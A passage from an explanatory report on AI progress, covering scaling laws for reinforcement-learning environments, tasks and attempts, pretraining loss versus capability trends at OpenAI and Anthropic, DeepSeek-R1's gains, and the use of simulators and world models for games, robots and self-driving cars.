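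Khatri and colleagues increased compute by training repeatedly on the same set of about 52,000 maths problems, so the limited supply of problems may explain part of the ceiling. In another study, He and colleagues examined what a developer should add instead. They varied the numbers of environments, tasks and attempts per task one at a time, over a 32-fold range, while holding the other two at high levels. Their models had 4 to 14 billion parameters.

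They defined loss as the negative logarithm of the success rate and fitted a power law to each input. The part of the loss that an input can remove shrinks in proportion to *D*^(−α), where *D* is the amount of that input. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter model on maths and code:

| Input | Exponent α | Removable loss left after doubling | Increase needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
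| Environments | 0.41 | 75% | 5.4× |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 84% | 14× |
| Attempts per task | 0.11 | 93% | roughly 500× |

For example, if a model succeeds 40% of the time and adding environments alone could raise this to at most 67%, doubling the number of environments would raise it to about 45%. Repeated attempts do so little because they mostly refine the model's estimate of what works on a task it has already explored. The comparison even favoured repeated attempts, since increasing them 32-fold also used 32 times as many tokens, while the experiments on environments and tasks kept the amount of training almost constant. When He and colleagues corrected for this, the exponent for attempts fell to 0.07–0.08.

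A new "environment" here can mean a new world or a new structure. A new world is a different code repository, app or website with its own contents. A new structure changes how an existing world works, for example by giving the agent different tools or a Python session that persists between commands. The maths-and-code experiments had only one world, so the 0.41 in the table comes entirely from new structures. Where He and colleagues could separate the two, the exponent was 0.44 for worlds and 0.28 for structures, about the same as for tasks. The exponent for changing only the contents of an existing environment was 0.07.

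A direct comparison by He and colleagues supports training models in more varied environments. Each model trained on 64 coding environments with the same amount of compute. A model trained on 64 variants of one repository solved 18.0% of tasks in unfamiliar repositories, while a model trained on eight variants of each of eight repositories solved 26.1%. The benefit of adding tasks also depends on the variety of environments. With few environments, more tasks barely improved the model, so a company that writes thousands of tasks for a handful of environments may see little benefit.

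He and colleagues found the same order of exponents for environments, tasks and attempts in all 21 combinations of model, training method and subject they tested. They claim only this order, not the exact exponents, and they did not test it on frontier models. A much larger model may already handle so many kinds of software that training on another would help little. Within the range of model sizes they studied, the exponent for environments rose slightly with size, from 0.38 to 0.43, but the uncertainties overlap.

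The best input to buy depends on its price as well as its exponent. Generating a new structure cost about 23 times as much as generating a task ($4.10 against $0.18), so tasks were the better buy where the exponents were similar. He and colleagues calculate that new worlds give the best return if they cost up to about $40 each, and they suspect that a repository with a working test system costs more than that. The $20,000 website replicas cost far more, but the tasks that developers buy also cost over a thousand times as much as the generated ones, so the $40 threshold doesn't apply to developers' purchases.

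In every case He and colleagues calculated costs for, making more attempts at the same tasks ranked last among uses of the budget. To test this, they trained a 14-billion-parameter model with the mix their formulas recommended. It reached a success rate of 51.3%, compared with 42.9% when almost all of the same budget went to repeated attempts. With an eighth of the budget or less, the choice of mix changed the success rate by only about one percentage point.

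### When synthetic data outweighs real data

Synthetic data is cheap to generate, so developers may be tempted to use mostly that. To measure how far they can go, He and colleagues mixed real and synthetic data in different ratios while keeping the total constant. When success fell 5% below the result with real data alone, they called it "collapse", a strong word for a fairly small loss. This happened at 9.4 synthetic environments for each real one, 3.4 synthetic tasks for each real task, and 1.4 synthetic attempts for each real attempt. At those ratios, about 90% of environments were synthetic, but only 58% of attempts were. Other generation methods gave somewhat different ratios, but they were still highest for environments and lowest for attempts.

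He and colleagues explain the order by how much outside checking each kind of data gets. A computer has to run an environment's code, so many errors show up immediately. The main check on a synthetic task is whether a grader can verify the answer, but verifiable tasks can still be too easy or unlike real work. Synthetic attempts come from the model itself, so training on them can reinforce its existing biases.

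Wang and colleagues trained their models without any real environments, and the models still improved. This is compatible with the measured collapse because they compared their models with the same models before training, while He and colleagues compared synthetic data with an equal amount of real data. He and colleagues estimated that when half of the environments were synthetic, each synthetic one was worth about 71% of a real one. At a few dollars each, synthetic environments are good value, particularly for software whose owners won't let agents practise on the original.

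## How much of the gain came from reinforcement learning and how much from pretraining

Developers measure pretraining loss on the base model, before reinforcement learning begins. If two models have the same loss but very different capabilities, most of the difference must come from what happened after pretraining. Outsiders could rarely make this comparison for closed models until November 2026, when OpenAI published loss figures going back to GPT-3.5. Anthropic published its own loss curve 12 days later.

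### OpenAI's loss figures

OpenAI tested the base models of 13 systems on one fixed set of code from its own codebase, which it keeps out of the training data. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI already relied on such code when it developed GPT-4.5. Public test questions, or close copies of them, often appear in training data from the web, so a better score on a public test may only reflect memorization.

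The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a 37% chance. That chance rises to 40% at a loss of 0.91 and 47% at 0.76.

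Very little of this improvement came between GPT-4 and the end of 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, almost three years its senior. The main exception in between was GPT-4.5, an unusually large model. Epoch AI's capability scores for the same models look very different:

| Model | Release | Pretraining loss | Epoch Capabilities Index |
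|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | about 0.99 | 118.6 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 125.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | close to GPT-4's | 152.0 |

OpenAI's models gained 26 points while their loss barely changed. Mowshowitz concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. That may understate pretraining's contribution, because a newer base model can reach the same loss with less training compute, or with fewer parameters, which makes it cheaper to run. These savings leave more compute for reinforcement learning and long answers, but they don't appear on a chart of loss against release date. Raschka would like to see the same figures plotted against training compute, which would show at least the savings in training.

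### GPT-4o and o3

The reasoning model o3 came out in April 2025, 11 months after GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the two models had roughly the same pretraining loss, but that GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and it attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. An older version of the index gives scores of 128.3 and 146.8, which narrows the gap from 22 points to 18.5. Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for the two models, 118 to 131 and 144 to 149, do not overlap.

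GPT-4.5, which OpenAI made with more pretraining at around the same time as o3, scored 137.2. That is about 9 points above the first GPT-4o, or about half the gain that o3 made without lower loss. Those 9 points may not all come from its size, because GPT-4.1, a much cheaper model released two months later, scored 137.4.

GPT-4o and o3 differ in more than reinforcement learning. OpenAI may also have changed the worked examples it used in post-training, and o3 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI finds that such reasoning does not reduce a model's loss. A comparison at equal loss therefore measures the combined effect of everything that came after pretraining, including the extra computation during use.

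The comparison also doesn't show that reinforcement learning could have produced o3 from a weaker base model. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the other methods as mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from pretraining. Raschka similarly says that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply the knowledge to a task. If they are right, o3 gained so much because its base model already had extensive knowledge of mathematics and code.

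Anthropic has seen the same pattern in its own models. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary, reports Kaplan as saying that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised capability on measures such as Epoch AI's index while loss barely changed. Kaplan takes this as a reason not to rely on loss alone when setting limits on AI development. Lorica notes that a limit on loss would also give developers a reason to use more reinforcement learning.

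### Why loss fell faster in 2026

After the long flat stretch, OpenAI's loss began to drop quickly. Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the published figures, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. Loss falls by 0.022 a year on the first line and by 0.156 a year on the second, which starts in February 2026 and is 7.1 times as steep. METR now gives a range of four to ten times for the speedup, depending on how one fits the trend.

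The sevenfold figure is high in large part because the earlier period was so slow. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which were released about a year apart according to Epoch AI. The decline in 2026 is only about twice as fast as that.

In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user gw (2026) thinks OpenAI was simply catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. Its research and stock of chips kept growing during that time, and once it fixed the problem, it used all of them at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the break in METR's fit, and OpenAI followed it with a stronger base model five or six months later. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, which would have left time for at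 least one further increase in scale. gw doesn't claim that this account is definitely true, but calls it the hypothesis that other explanations have to beat.

Better training data could also have contributed. In experiments with small models, Patel and Han found that newer text saved about three times as much compute as newer recipes. More or better code in the training mix would help most on a test made entirely of code. AI help with research is a third possible contributor. Pachocki thinks it is conceivable that AI will help produce an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, so he apparently expects the largest effect to come after the period on the chart.

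Some observers doubt the curve itself. OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out set is small, but every model is tested on the same passages, so an unusually difficult sample should raise all the losses together and barely affect the comparison. The bigger risk is that code from one company doesn't represent text in general. Evidence from open-weight models eases this concern. Ivanov found that these models improved about half as fast as the open-weight frontier when their loss stayed the same, and the results were similar with code, web text and a mixture of other data.

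A change of tokenizer may also distort the middle of the curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split text with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while GPT-4o uses about 200,000. A larger vocabulary packs the same text into fewer tokens, each of which carries more information and is harder to predict. If the new tokenizer needs 5% fewer tokens for the same code, a model that predicts the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. Mowshowitz was unsure whether OpenAI had corrected for this. If it hadn't, the curve understates the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Comparing GPT-4o with o3 is safer because both came after the change, and a change in 2024 can't explain a break in 2026.

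Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but can't rule it out. Kaplan has now supplied figures from a second company, Anthropic, which provide a check. According to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less distinct, partly because its loss had already been falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so the slopes can't be compared directly.

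Anthropic's steadier curve fits gw's explanation fairly well, since a company that never stalled has less to catch up on. If Anthropic's smaller acceleration is real, though, it must have another cause.

### Faster loss without faster capability

Capability scores did not start rising faster when OpenAI's loss began falling faster. Techkoll describes a METR research note of 5 December 2026, by Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, that found no matching acceleration in either Epoch AI's index or METR's similar one.

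A rough calculation shows why this is odd. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, loss fell by 0.08 and the score on Epoch AI's index rose by 7 points. At that ratio, the decline in loss in 2026 would by itself add about 14 points a year, as much as the best score was already gaining from all causes. The ratio could be badly wrong, because both scores are uncertain by several points and post-training also changed between the two models. But even a third of that effect should have raised the best score's growth from 14 to almost 19 points a year, if everything else kept improving as before.

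The note offers a possible explanation. Models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and getting better at this can raise benchmark scores even when loss hardly changes. The balance between lower loss and better token use has varied over time among OpenAI's models, and both indexes let models use output tokens flexibly. OpenAI may have gained mostly from better token use in 2024 and 2025 and more from pretraining in 2026, with a similar total gain each year. The note presents this as a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports. If the hypothesis is right, the split between pretraining and reinforcement learning for o3 doesn't apply to the models of 2026.

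### Did reasoning models cause the earlier acceleration?

Epoch AI's index had sped up once before, in April 2024, after which its best score grew 90% faster than in the previous two years. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both dates are near the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train with a lot of reinforcement learning.

The first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out in September 2024, five months after the break in the index, so the timing doesn't match perfectly. A commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* suggests that reinforcement learning helped before models wrote long chains of reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, was so good at software engineering that people suspected Anthropic had used reinforcement learning to train it. But nostalgebraist finds no speed-up among Anthropic's models in 2024 and traces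 the break to OpenAI alone, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. The exact month of the break may not mean much, since new top scores arrive only a few times a year. OpenAI's pretraining loss was almost flat at the time, so its faster progress in 2024 and 2025 must have come mainly from later stages of training.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the link with reasoning models more formally. The researchers used four measures: the capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of maths benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. They fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date, and checked how well each predicted later results. They then added the next result and repeated the test, judging the curves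 mainly on predictions up to six months ahead.

On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted the results almost as well, so the evidence for an acceleration is much stronger than the evidence for any particular rate of growth.

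The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code, with no external tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of work. The result could mean recent gains depend on reinforcement learning targeted at particular kinds of work, or on having many attempts and tools during use. It is weak evidence for either explanation because the data include only about a year of models from before reasoning models.

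The three measures that accelerated draw heavily on programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. It also warns against attributing the difference between the two lines to reinforcement learning alone, because within the same few months developers increased its use, had models write out their reasoning, and gave them more compute during use.

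### DeepSeek-R1's published scores

DeepSeek was more open than OpenAI about what reinforcement learning did to its model. In January 2025 it described R1-Zero, an experiment that applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model of DeepSeek-V3, mostly on problems with checkable answers. The model's average success rate on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Pretraining can't account for the difference, since the base model was the same before and after.

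DeepSeek also tried large-scale reinforcement learning on a smaller base model, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen. After more than 10,000 training steps, the model scored only 47.0% on the same problems. This result supports Pachocki's view that reinforcement learning achieves more when pretraining has gone further, although the two base models differed in their data as well as their size.

The finished model, R1, was trained in several rounds that combined reinforcement learning with worked examples. Its gains over DeepSeek-V3 were uneven. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems, compared with 39.2% for V3. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real software bugs, the score rose only from 42.0% to 49.2%, and on the exam questions of MMLU from 88.5% to 90.8%. R1 had little room to improve on MMLU but much more on SWE-bench. V3 had learned from the outputs of an earlier R1-type model, so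 these differences probably understate the full effect.

Epoch AI's index suggests a much smaller gain, with scores of 139.3 for R1 and 136.5 for V3, and their uncertainty ranges overlap. The V3 score is for a version from March 2025, two months after R1, so it doesn't measure performance before the reinforcement learning.

### Better training or longer answers?

R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training. The rise from 15.6% to 71.0% therefore reflects both better reasoning and more computation on each problem. DeepSeek then raised the score from 71.0% to 86.7% through extra computation alone, by having R1-Zero attempt each problem 64 times and taking the most common answer.

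To separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of a larger token limit, a developer could test the model before and after reinforcement learning, each time with a small and a large limit. The two effects probably wouldn't simply add together. A base model allowed to write 30,000 tokens may ramble or repeat itself, while a reasoning model cut off after 500 can't use much of what it has learned. The UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests showed this kind of interaction, with newer models gaining more from a large token limit than older ones.

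Ord argued in 2025 that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from this ability to use longer answers, and that the training itself scales poorly. He compared two charts that OpenAI had published for o1, one plotting accuracy on AIME against compute for reinforcement learning and the other against compute during use. Accuracy rose steadily on a logarithmic scale in both, but about twice as steeply in the second. An improvement that takes 100 times the compute during use would therefore take about 10,000 times the compute in training. If he is right, developers will rely more on longer answers, which take extra compute every time someone uses the model.

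Early gains from reinforcement learning may have required relatively little additional compute because developers used so little for it at first. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute for pretraining and 1 for reinforcement learning. Multiplying the reinforcement learning compute by 100 roughly doubles the total, from 101 to 200. Another hundredfold increase would raise the total to 10,100, about 50 times as much.

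Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes the idea that progress comes from developers spending ever more on each answer. A comment on the essay proposes checking whether the cost of running models doubles faster than their time horizon does. If the horizon doubles every five months and the cost per task every ten, then after ten months a model does four times as much human work per task for twice the price, so each hour of work costs half as much. This would show that longer answers are affordable, but not that they contributed little, because a model could use ten times as many tokens at the same cost if the price per token fell by 90%.

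Results from longer training runs answer only part of Ord's argument. Microsoft (2026) reports that its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1's scores in maths, programming and software repair kept rising log-linearly over many thousands of steps of reinforcement learning. Distillation is an unlikely explanation, because the company wanted the model to learn these skills instead of copying them from a stronger one. The results show that reinforcement learning doesn't stall quickly, but each further gain of the same size still requires multiplying the compute by the same factor.

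A better reply is that Ord's slope describes one model and one training method, while developers also change what they train on and how. Varying the environments gave He and colleagues far larger gains than repeating attempts, and Khatri and colleagues raised the level at which performance plateaued by changing the method. A curve from a single run of o1 includes no such improvements, so it probably understates what reinforcement learning can still contribute. How far these improvements offset the poor returns to compute is unknown, because the leading developers have not published results from experiments that vary the environments, training compute and answer length separately.

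## Simulators for games, robots and vehicles

Language-model agents practise on software, such as replica websites, which developers can copy exactly. A robot's control program has to practise either on a physical robot, which is slow and wears out, or in a simulator, a program that calculates how a situation changes after each action. Developers can copy and reset a simulator too, and it often runs faster than real time. The simulator also records the true position of every object, so a grader can check whether a cup is on the shelf without interpreting a camera image.

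If a robot arm needs a million 30-second attempts to learn a grasp, one real arm would take about 8,300 hours, or almost a year without a break, and someone would have to put the object back each time. A simulator running 1,000 copies at ten times real speed would finish in 50 minutes. Simulators can match board games perfectly, but how much simulated practice helps a real arm depends on how closely the simulator matches reality.

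### Self-play in AlphaZero

A program that applies the rules of chess is an exact simulator of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how DeepMind's AlphaZero used such simulators to learn chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. It started with the rules and no human games. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and a forecast of the result, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win.

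The weights are random at first, and training repeats one cycle. Before each move, a search program explores possible continuations. It favours moves that it has rarely tried, that have a high probability, or that lead to positions with a good forecast. The share of the search that each move receives becomes a new set of probabilities, π, from which AlphaZero picks its move. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules supply the result, *z*. The training program then adjusts the weights to reduce

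loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large. The first part penalises bad forecasts. If *v* was 0.2 and the player went on to win, it equals 0.64. The second part is smallest when the network's probabilities match those from the search. Because the search looks ahead, its choices are usually better than the network's first guess, so the network learns to produce immediately what previously took a search. The next search then starts from better guesses. The opponent also improves at the same rate as the player, which keeps the games at a useful level of difficulty without anyone having to choose new tasks.

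DeepMind's training for chess took nine hours and about 44 million games, according to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025). DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to play the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. Played one after another at an hour each, those games would take about 5,000 years. Each game-playing chip finished a game every 3.7 seconds on average.

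AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It also beat the shogi program Elmo by 90 games to 8, with two draws, and a version of DeepMind's earlier Go program by 60 to 40. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, but its trained network made up for the smaller search.

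The same method worked for all three games, but DeepMind had to train a separate network for each. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well. These games also have complete rules and an undisputed winner, which few practical tasks have.

### Scaling laws in two video games

Games are also convenient for measuring what extra compute achieves in reinforcement learning. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, used two video games that generate new levels: Starpilot, a spaceship shooter, and Craftax, in which a character gathers materials, fights and explores dungeons. They used small training runs to predict the best settings and model size for larger runs, and how well those runs would perform.

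The average game score was hard to extrapolate because points don't track learning smoothly. The researchers therefore converted scores into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Two agents play the same 1,024 levels separately, and on each level the higher score counts as a win. For runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP, the best ratings followed

Starpilot: Elo = 241 log₁₀ C − 3,186

Craftax: Elo = 224 log₁₀ C − 1,987,

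where *C* is training compute. An agent with ten times the compute of another should therefore beat it on about 80% of Starpilot levels and 78% of Craftax levels.

At 10¹⁸ FLOP, the predictions were within 45 points of the best result. At 10¹⁹, a hundred times the compute of the largest run used to fit the formulas, they were about 80 points too high in both games. Scores in Craftax may have been levelling off, because the last tenfold increase in compute added only 98 points instead of 224. Some of that shortfall could be because the researchers tried several model sizes at 10¹⁸ but only the predicted one at 10¹⁹.

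The largest Craftax run scored 54.0% on the game's benchmark, up from a previous published best of 20.6%. It used 135 billion frames of experience, 34 times as many as the previous record holder and equal to 143 years of play at 30 frames a second. With ten times the compute, the best results come from a model about 2.7 times as large, trained on 3.7 times as many frames. This gives slightly more weight to data than Chinchilla's rule for language models, which scales model size and training text equally.

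Zheng and colleagues doubt that every environment has such a law because they found one exception. At around 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP in Craftax, a smaller model temporarily beat a larger one. At that stage, agents were giving up fights with enemies to learn a more rewarding skill, entering the dungeon. The researchers suspect that swapping one skill for another needed no extra capacity, so the smaller model benefited from having seen more frames. They also tested only one training algorithm.

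### Physics engines and random variation

A robot simulator relies on a physics engine, which calculates forces, contacts and movements in very short time steps. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) simulates a robot arm whose parts cost about $120–150. Its engine takes 240 steps a second, and the policy (the model that controls the arm) outputs an action 30 times a second.

No simulator matches the physical world exactly. *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes errors in what the robot observes, in how objects move, and in how the robot carries out commands. Together, these errors cause the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a system trained in simulation moves to hardware. Reinforcement learning can widen the gap by strengthening behaviour that succeeds only in the simulator. If simulated friction is too high, for example, a policy may learn a weak grip that would drop a real object.

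The standard remedy is domain randomization. Developers train the policy on many values of friction instead of searching for the correct one, and they also vary masses, lighting, camera positions and delays. A policy that works across these variations is more likely to work on the real robot, as long as real conditions fall within the range. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) traces the method from 2017, when Sadeghi and Levine used it to fly a real quadrotor drone with a policy trained on randomly varied images of computer-designed buildings. A year later, Peng and colleagues varied mass, friction, damping and delay, and their policy could push objects with a real robot arm without further training.

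Random variation can't fix every fault in a simulator. In 2018, researchers working on four-legged robots had to model the motors more accurately before varying what they still didn't know. Choosing the ranges also takes work, because a narrow range may leave out the real conditions and a very wide one may make the task needlessly hard. OpenAI automated the choice in 2019 by widening the ranges as the policy improved, and trained a robot hand to manipulate a real Rubik's Cube. Another method, SimOpt, uses recordings from the real robot to adjust the ranges until simulated movements match real ones. Both methods can adjust only the conditions that someone thought to vary. The known theoretical limits on the gap between simulation and reality offer little reassurance, because they assume a finite set of actions, as *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up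 and Stabilization* (2026) notes, and most robots can apply any force within a range.

### Success in simulation and on hardware

Hickok tested five systems both in the simulator and on the physical arm. None had trained on real data from his setup. Their tasks included placing one object between two others. Each system succeeded 9 to 31 percentage points more often in simulation, but the systems ranked in the same order in both settings. That would happen by chance only once in 120 times, so this simulator seems useful for choosing between systems, though not for predicting how often they will succeed.

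That finding doesn't carry over to every simulator. *Zero-HLM* (2026) compares two policies for a humanoid robot, one trained on 100 real demonstrations and the other on 100 simulated ones:

| Training data | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 100 real demonstrations | 31% | 40% |
| 100 simulated demonstrations | 39% | 35% |

Each policy did better in the setting it had trained in, so a developer who tested only in simulation would have picked the wrong one. But the simulated demonstrations were nearly as useful as real ones on the physical robot. Hickok also cites a re-test of SIMPLER, a widely used simulator, in which the simulator's ranking of five policies agreed only weakly with the results of more than 1,000 real trials.

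Some control policies work almost as well on hardware as in simulation. In *HuGo* (2026), language models wrote control programs for a humanoid robot. For each of two tasks, the researchers ran the three programs with the best simulated results on the real robot. The best real success rates were 93.3% and 66.7%, close to the simulated ones. Other programs succeeded less often than in simulation, mainly because contact forces and the robot's response to commands differed. Each program had only 15 trials, so these rates are rough, and the 66.7% result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 38% to 88%. Reporting the best of three also makes the transfer look better than it typically is.

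### Learned world models

A world model learns from recorded experience to predict what will happen after an action, which is useful because engineers can't write down the physics of every material or the behaviour of every pedestrian. Danijar Hafner's Dreamer systems learn such a model and then practise on sequences of events that it generates. The third version collected diamonds in the video game Minecraft without any human examples, and the fourth collected them after training only on recordings of play. Google DeepMind's Genie models generate interactive scenes as video. Genie 3, released in August 2025, can create a world from a text description and keep it consistent for a few minutes.

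Errors in world models build up because each prediction becomes the starting point for the next. In their survey of text-based world models, Li and colleagues cite about 99% accuracy per step in text games with a simple structure. At that rate, a 200-step sequence has a 13% chance of being entirely right if errors are independent and nothing corrects them. An early mistake, such as a door that opens without its key, can make the rest of the sequence useless for training.

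Developers can limit the loss of accuracy by keeping generated sequences short or regularly replacing the model's predictions with real observations. For web pages, some have the model predict only what changes after a click, since most of the page stays the same. This saves computation, but one study in the survey found that descriptions of changes lost accuracy faster over long sequences than predictions of the full page.

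A world model's errors are especially harmful when it wrongly predicts success. Hickok cites evidence that released world models often predict success for robot attempts that failed in reality. A policy trained on those predictions would be rewarded for failing. World models also need a lot of real data to begin with, so they extend it more than they replace it. One model of the web in Li and colleagues' survey learned from 1.06 million recorded browsing sequences.

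### Simulation for driving

Self-driving car companies need simulation because the events that matter most are rare and dangerous. A company can take a recording of a real drive, change the speed of a cyclist or the moment a pedestrian steps out, and test how its software reacts. It can also run each new version of the software through thousands of past near-misses before putting it on the road. By 2020, Waymo had driven about 20 million miles on public roads and 15 billion in simulation.

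That ratio is a poor measure of how much the cars learned from simulation, because a simulated mile can be a carefully chosen emergency or the thousandth repeat of an empty road. Simulated people must also react realistically. If the other cars repeat their recorded movements, a car that brakes earlier than the original driver may get hit from behind by one that would have slowed down in reality.

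Researchers at Waymo measured part of simulation's contribution in 2022. They trained one driving model to imitate human drivers, using more than 100,000 miles of recordings, and trained another the same way but added reinforcement learning in simulation. The model with the added training failed 38% less often in the most difficult situations. Imitation alone already worked well in easy situations, which the recordings covered thoroughly. The tests also took place in simulation, so the result doesn't show how many real crashes the extra training would prevent.

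In February 2026, Waymo announced a world model, based on Genie 3, that simulates driving by generating matching camera images and lidar readings (distance measurements by laser). It can produce scenes that the company's cars have almost never recorded, such as a tornado. However, there are fewer recordings to check the rarer scenes against.

### What today's robots learned from

Simulation alone can teach a robot some simple skills. Hickok cites MolmoB0T, a system that succeeded in 79.2% of real pick-and-place attempts without any real demonstrations. In *ARSTAG* (2026), policies trained on demonstrations generated in simulation succeeded 57.5–77.5% of the time across seven real tasks. Fine-tuning a pretrained robot model on the same kind of data raised the best result to 92.5%, for grasping a brick. Inserting screws and stacking small blocks remained difficult because they require precise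 alignment.

Mixing simulated and real data often works better than using real data alone. *Physical AI* describes an experiment in which adding simulated data to real demonstrations raised average success on six real tasks from 45% to 83%. This shows that simulation can help when real demonstrations are limited, but not that it would help as much when they are plentiful. Simulated data also doesn't always save human effort. People controlled Hickok's simulated arm by hand to record 3,629 demonstrations, which took 18.5 hours of robot time.

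Google DeepMind's vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements, depend heavily on real demonstrations and general pretraining. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) lists the training data as recordings from three kinds of real robot, together with text, images and video from the internet. Researchers used simulation for testing instead. They ran more than 90% of the test episodes during development in a simulator, which let them compare many designs quickly before confirming the results on hardware. The company trained Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, on data from human-controlled robots, video examples and simulations.

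Pretraining reduces the number of demonstrations that a new robot needs. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), the small On-Device 2 model typically adapts to an unfamiliar two-armed robot with fewer than 200 examples. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) compares the model with its predecessor on robots that were new to both. With the most training data per task, the newer model succeeded 53.3% of the time on one robot and 75.6% on another, compared with 6.7% and 33.3% for the older one. Both had the same hours of data for each task, so the difference must come from the models themselves and what they had learned before.

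General language models can help too. In one of Hickok's simulated comparisons, a pretrained robot policy completed 53% of the tasks by itself. When OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol planned the work in code and left the grasping to that policy, the rate rose to 85%. On the real arm, the rate rose only from 53% to 64%, and with 45 attempts each, chance could explain the difference.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5, announced in November 2026, achieved a 96% success rate in a pick-and-pack pilot with Mercedes-Benz. That rate measures the whole system on one kind of job, so it doesn't show how much simulation, demonstrations and pretraining each contributed. The evidence from the earlier Gemini models suggests that simulation sped up development and supplied some of the practice, while most of the ability to understand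 instructions and handle new objects came from pretraining and real robot data.

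## How methods and models spread between countries

Google's robot models share their basic design, the Transformer, with nearly all leading language models. Google published the design in 2017, and developers in China, France and elsewhere have built on it without repeating the research that produced it. Newer methods have also spread from China to the United States. A laboratory that adopts a method from abroad saves some research, but it still has to do a good deal of work to produce a better model.

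### From publication to a working model

A paper describes an idea, usually with test results and sometimes with code. Released model weights provide more, because anyone can run the finished model, adapt it and inspect its design. Neither normally includes the training data or a record of what didn't work.

Another laboratory then has to reproduce the method from whatever is public. DeepMind, in London, announced in late 2020 that AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins, but it did not publish the details until July 2021. By then a small academic team in Seattle that knew only the outline of the design had built a similar system. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that this took about seven months. The Seattle system was trained for four weeks on 64 chips and scored 80.3% on a test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%.

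Many ideas fail when a developer combines them with its own data and design, or tries them in a larger model. Magic, a company that trains coding models, tests ideas in NanoGPT speedruns, public contests to train a small language model as fast as possible. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that many changes that improved tiny models did not improve large ones. The company's first larger runs kept breaking down until it fixed bugs, numerical precision and the rules for adjusting settings as models grow.

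A full-sized training run can cost millions of dollars and take about three months, during which the leading developers make further progress. Developers that copy others' methods also still need to do their own research. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

### The Transformer

The Transformer built on attention, a mechanism that lets a model use information from any earlier word. Researchers in Montreal and Bremen introduced it for translation in 2014. In June 2017, eight researchers at Google showed that a network could rely on attention alone, without reading word by word as older designs did. Their larger translation model trained for three and a half days on eight chips, which was little enough computing that many laboratories could check the result.

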